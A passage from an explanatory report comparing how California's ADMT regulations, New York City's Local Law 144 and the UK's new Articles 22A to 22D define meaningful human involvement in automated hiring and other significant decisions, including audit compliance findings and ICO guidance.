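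The revision also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions and dropped a duty to notify people after an adverse decision. In one respect the agency strengthened the right to opt out, by deleting an exception that would have let businesses refuse opt-outs for security, fraud prevention or safety reasons.

Agency staff estimated that the revised package would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. They also predicted that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, according to *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a CalMatters article republished by LAist. A coalition of unions and civil society groups described the estimate differently, saying that 10% of all firms under the state's privacy act would be subject to the ADMT rules.

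EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment* (2025) argued that "even a modicum of human involvement" would now take a tool outside the rules. That overstates the change, because a reviewer must meet all three conditions. The letter's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that an employer decides for itself whether its recruiters meet the conditions. If it decides they do, it doesn't have to tell anyone about the tool, so neither the workers nor the agency would know there was a judgment to challenge.

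The agency replied that a business can't "self-certify" to avoid the rules, because using ADMT without following them would violate the privacy act. This is legally correct, but it doesn't explain how the agency would discover the violation.

The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. CalChamber still opposed them, predicting significant harm to the state's economy. According to the agency's timeline, California's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the deadline for businesses to comply with the ADMT requirements.

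### What New York City's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that employers use in hiring and promotion. It doesn't require human review, but employers must have the software independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and post a notice with the job listing.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people from one group by the highest rate for any group. If the tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

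The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, this happens when the employer:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment.

New York's test therefore depends on how much the score counts, while California's depends on what the reviewer knows, examines and can change.

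### One résumé tool used in five ways

Suppose a company hires accountants in Los Angeles and New York. Its software scores each résumé from 0 to 100. Only the recruiter's work differs between the rows below.

| What the recruiter does | California's ADMT rules | New York City's law |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the applicants whom the software rejects | Apply | Applies |
| Clicks "confirm" on a list of proposed rejections | Apply | Applies |
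| Reads every résumé, understands the score and can depart from it, but gives it more weight than anything else | Do not apply | Applies |
| Does the same, but gives the score no more weight than work experience or a writing test | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Reads every résumé and gives the score that same modest weight, but doesn't know how to interpret it | Probably apply | Does not apply |

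In the third row, California's rules don't cover the tool because the recruiter is competent, but New York's law still applies because the score counts most. California's 2024 draft would have covered it too. In the last row, the recruiter can't interpret the score and so fails California's first condition, but the recruiter's knowledge is irrelevant to New York's test.

Under both laws, a company has fewer duties if its recruiters really judge the applicants, but it gets the same reduction by only claiming that they do. An applicant can't see whether a recruiter opened her résumé or how much the automated score counted.

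Even when the California and New York City laws apply, a job applicant may not get a human decision. In New York City, she can read the results of a bias audit. In California, she gets a notice and can ask for an explanation, but the company can use the hiring exception to avoid offering an appeal. If the software marks her down for a two-year gap she spent caring for a parent, neither law guarantees that a recruiter will consider the reason.

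### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few New York employers have published audits under the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months.

In a larger study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators took the position of job seekers, checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires, and recorded their experience. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%). The students may have missed some, but ordinary applicants would have had the same difficulty. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

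The other 373 employers, which posted no audit, did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, or might use it but believe that its recruiters keep enough discretion to put the tool outside the law. It might also be ignoring a duty that clearly applies. The researchers call the absence of a posted audit "null compliance" because a careers page without one doesn't show whether the employer is complying with the law or breaking it.

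Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether it covers them, according to NYSSCPA, the state's society of accountants. That discretion may also affect which results become public. Nearly all the audits in the study had impact ratios above 0.8, and a common rule of thumb treats ratios below that level as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have been more likely to decide that the law did not apply to them.

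The study can't measure how many employers used this argument because the researchers had no access to hiring processes. Someone would have to inspect employers' records or interview recruiters. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, could do that more easily than a student or a job applicant.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. It covered the first two years of enforcement, July 2023 to June 2025, and called the department's work "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

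The clearest evidence came from 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed. The department had found one case of possible non-compliance among them, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were only potential breaches, and a single company could account for more than one. Still, the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases, and it suggests that DCWP missed problems.

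The audit also criticised how the department handled complaints. Its findings included inconsistent intake, incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. An applicant who doesn't know that software scored her résumé is unlikely to complain, so a department that waits for complaints will hear least about employers that disclose nothing.

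The Comptroller's office made the same connection in a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog, reposted. DCWP had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Checking published audits more carefully would therefore solve only part of the problem. To test an employer's claim that the law does not cover its tool, DCWP would need to see how recruiters use the scores, for example by comparing a sample of scores with the final decisions.

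Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP committed to adopting most of the recommendations. DLA Piper told employers that they might face stricter enforcement. Better complaint handling and more inspections would make it riskier to ignore the law but would not change the definition, so an employer could still lawfully avoid the bias audit by giving the score less weight.

California's agency will face the same difficulty from January 2027, but it can demand a business's risk assessment reports, which the business must hand over within 30 days. Businesses that handle the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year must also publish how many requests to opt out of ADMT they received, granted and denied, with the 2027 figures due by July 2028. The figures don't have to include appeals to a human reviewer, and a company that considers its own reviewers sufficient human involvement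 may have no ADMT requests to report.

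## The United Kingdom's test of meaningful human involvement, 2025 to 2026

Britain's rules on automated decisions, like California's, apply only when no person has a real part in the decision. The British statute, unlike California's regulations, requires only that human involvement be "meaningful", which leaves the details to the regulator and ministers.

After Brexit, Britain kept the EU's Article 22, including its general ban on significant decisions made solely by software. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU regulation. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Introduction* to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) report on automated recruitment. The ICO was Britain's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026. The Information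 Commission then took over its functions and existing powers, according to the culture department's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026).

### The four new articles

Under Article 22A, in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules should therefore still cover a bank whose clerk clicks "confirm" on every loan refusal. European regulators had reached much the same result by interpretation, but a British applicant can now cite the Act's wording. Anyone judging the human involvement must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to analyse or predict things like someone's behaviour. The rules cover only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

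Article 22B keeps a ban for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. Software can't make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless one of two conditions is met:

- the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use;
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest.

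The article also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests". These are pre-approved public-interest purposes for which an organisation doesn't have to weigh the impact on individuals.

Organisations can now let software make other significant decisions on almost any legal ground for using personal data, if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention, and contest it.

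Article 22D lets ministers adjust the rules by regulations that Parliament must approve. Ministers can add to the safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C. They can also specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, which may matter more. They could not abolish the right to human intervention this way, but they could declare that a quick check of a benefit claim is meaningful involvement, and the right would then no longer apply to claims checked that way. They could also declare that a clerk's click is never meaningful involvement.

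Law enforcement bodies have their own version, which covers only adverse effects. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as automated only if no human has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result, so the rule would not apply if an officer could have intervened but never looked.

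### The case for the change and the objections

The government considered the old rules too complex, according to *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. It wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles to innovation and business efficiency while keeping strong safeguards.

While the bill was in Parliament, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, except where sensitive data was used, people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. It also warned that the bill might miss a chance to improve and clarify the safeguards.

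The change may be small for someone refused a car loan, because the old rule already let a bank decide by software if this was necessary for the contract, and gave the customer a right to human intervention afterwards. Job applicants probably lose more. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment describe consent and contract as unlikely grounds for using applicants' data in most cases, so employers that let software reject people would have struggled to fit within an exception to the old rule. They can now rely on their own legitimate interests, after weighing them against the impact on applicants.

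The old ban also protected people who never complained, whereas a person now looks at a rejected applicant's case only if she asks. The employer's duty to inform her about the decision partly makes up for this, and the old article did not list it among the minimum safeguards. The new law may also make employers more candid about automation. When fully automated rejections were usually illegal, employers had a strong reason to insist that a recruiter had made the decision. An employer that admits to automation now has to provide only the safeguards.

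### What the draft guidance asks of reviewers

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter that explains which automated decision-making (ADM) the law covers, a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
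- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list covers training, authority and information, but not time. The point about information is also narrower than California's condition, because it refers only to what the decision was based on, not to other relevant material such as a CV the software never processed.

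The person should meet these criteria for every decision. An employer can't check one application in 20 and treat all 20 as human decisions. The review must come before the employer acts on the result. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. Organisations should record what the person did.

The draft applies these ideas to several examples:

| Example | ICO's conclusion |
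|---|---|
| A business's system rejects a type of payment card that the business has chosen not to accept | Not a decision by the system, because a person set the rule |
| A lettings platform analyses someone's rental history, ratings and payments, then blocks a lease | A decision, because the system evaluates the person |
| An algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift from predictions of productivity | Covered, because nobody reviews or adjusts the rate |
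| A clocking-in system flags an employee as often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning | Meaningful human involvement |
| A bank's software sets credit limits, and a person looks only if the customer objects | No meaningful human involvement |
| A game profiles children to keep them playing longer | Probably a significant effect |
| A video service recommends films | Solely automated, but less likely to have a significant effect |

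In the HR example, the manager reviews the clocking-in data, but the example doesn't mention asking the employee for an explanation, such as a medical appointment. A manager who only confirmed that the system had counted correctly might pass the test without considering whether the warning was fair.

In another example, freezing someone's bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision, so the customer could ask for a person to review it. Colorado's 2026 act, by contrast, excludes fraud prevention.

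### Human intervention after the decision

The ICO distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens before a decision and can take that decision outside the rules, from human *intervention*, which a person requests afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets a somewhat higher standard for intervention than for involvement. The reviewer should have all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and should consider any new evidence the person provides. Random spot checks don't satisfy the duty to provide intervention, because the affected person doesn't initiate them.

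When an organisation announces a decision, it should explain how to challenge it. It must also explain the particular outcome, not just repeat its general privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know which data the bank used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

The organisation must act on a challenge within a month, but can take up to two more months if the challenge is complex or the person has made several requests. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers change the result, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the software.

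The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May. It planned to publish the final version in winter 2026, according to *Technology*, its list of guidance in preparation. On 13 November the new regulator, the Information Commission, said in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, that its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming. No final version appears to have followed by early December, so it isn't yet clear what the consultation changed. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) explains.

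### How 37 employers used hiring software

The ICO has tested the idea of meaningful involvement most thoroughly in recruitment. During 2025 it contacted 37 employers that it thought were likely to use automated hiring tools, covering a range of sectors, suppliers and hiring stages. It found them through web searches and case studies on suppliers' websites, then read their privacy notices or careers pages for signs of automated decisions. Sixteen employers met officials by video and 21 answered in writing. Some demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also received privacy notices, risk assessments and records of how employers used data.

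Most of the employers believed that their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 employers, 43% of the sample, were likely to be making solely automated decisions. The figure can't be applied to British employers in general because the ICO had looked for employers likely to use such tools. The ICO relied largely on what employers told and showed it, and it looked at their procedures, not at what happened to individual applicants.

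The main problem was uneven attention. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager their answers. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. It accepts human involvement as meaningful in another example, where a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, and can consult their CVs, before deciding.

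So with the same tool, decisions about successful applicants can count as human while rejections count as automated. Applying the test to each group separately is better than asking whether an employer has recruiters, because the rejected applicants are the ones who need protection.

Giving everyone that attention is expensive. The ICO describes a company with about 10,000 applicants for 100 trainee posts. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each application, the work would take more than 830 hours, or about 22 weeks for one full-time employee. The ICO also allows the company to let the software decide and provide the safeguards, so that a person reviews an application only when the applicant asks. Many employers will probably find this cheaper.

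Few of the employers were ready for the second option. Many had not set up the required safeguards because they didn't think they were making automated decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which they could build on. In a case study from the ICO's *DPIAs*, on data protection impact assessments, an employer scored interviews conducted by a chatbot. On its form, the employer answered "unsure" to whether the law on automated decisions applied. It rated the remaining risk as very high and went ahead without reducing it or consulting the ICO.

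The ICO does not count "kill questions" as automated decisions. These are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant may work in Britain or has a required qualification, and the wrong answer ends the application. The ICO reasons that the software only enforces a fixed rule. That reasoning is fair for questions about the right to work, but an applicant with an equivalent foreign qualification might answer "no" and have no right under these articles to explain the answer to anyone.

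### When software sorts people without deciding

The visa tool that the Home Office withdrew in 2020 also rated people red, amber or green, but its red rating brought more human attention, not less. In a test of human involvement, the cases the tool rated most suspicious would therefore show the most involvement. An officer who knows software has rated an applicant high-risk may read the same bank statement less favourably, and spending longer on the file doesn't correct a rating based partly on nationality.

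Such an applicant could use the ICO's draft to argue that the rating itself is a decision, because the draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what happens next. The Home Office could then no longer defend the tool by saying that it only allocated applications. But the applicant would still have to show that the rating had a significant effect on her and that no person was meaningfully involved in producing it. A rule triggered by material influence on a decision would suit her case better. Canada reduces the problem in its visa triage by hiding the system's analysis from officers.

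### What followed the recruitment review

The ICO sent the 16 employers its findings and recommendations and set a deadline for improvements, according to its *Next steps*. By March 2026 all 16 had agreed to act, and the ICO had asked them for evidence that they had done so. It did not name the employers, which had taken part voluntarily. *Recruitment rewired*, the report's summary, states that the work was not an audit or investigation. The ICO examined documents and rejected some employers' accounts of their own systems, so the work went further than self-reporting, but not as far as a compulsory inspection.

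The review also can't show how many employers broke the old ban. At first, the ICO chose not to ask employers which exception they relied on, because the law was about to change. Some may have been making decisions in a way that was unlawful when the review began but became lawful in February 2026, provided they added the safeguards.

The regulator can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of people's rights under the UK GDPR. Critics doubt that it pursues individual complaints. In June 2026 it faced a threat of legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). A job applicant whose employer ignored her request for human intervention would have to use the same complaints system or go to court herself.
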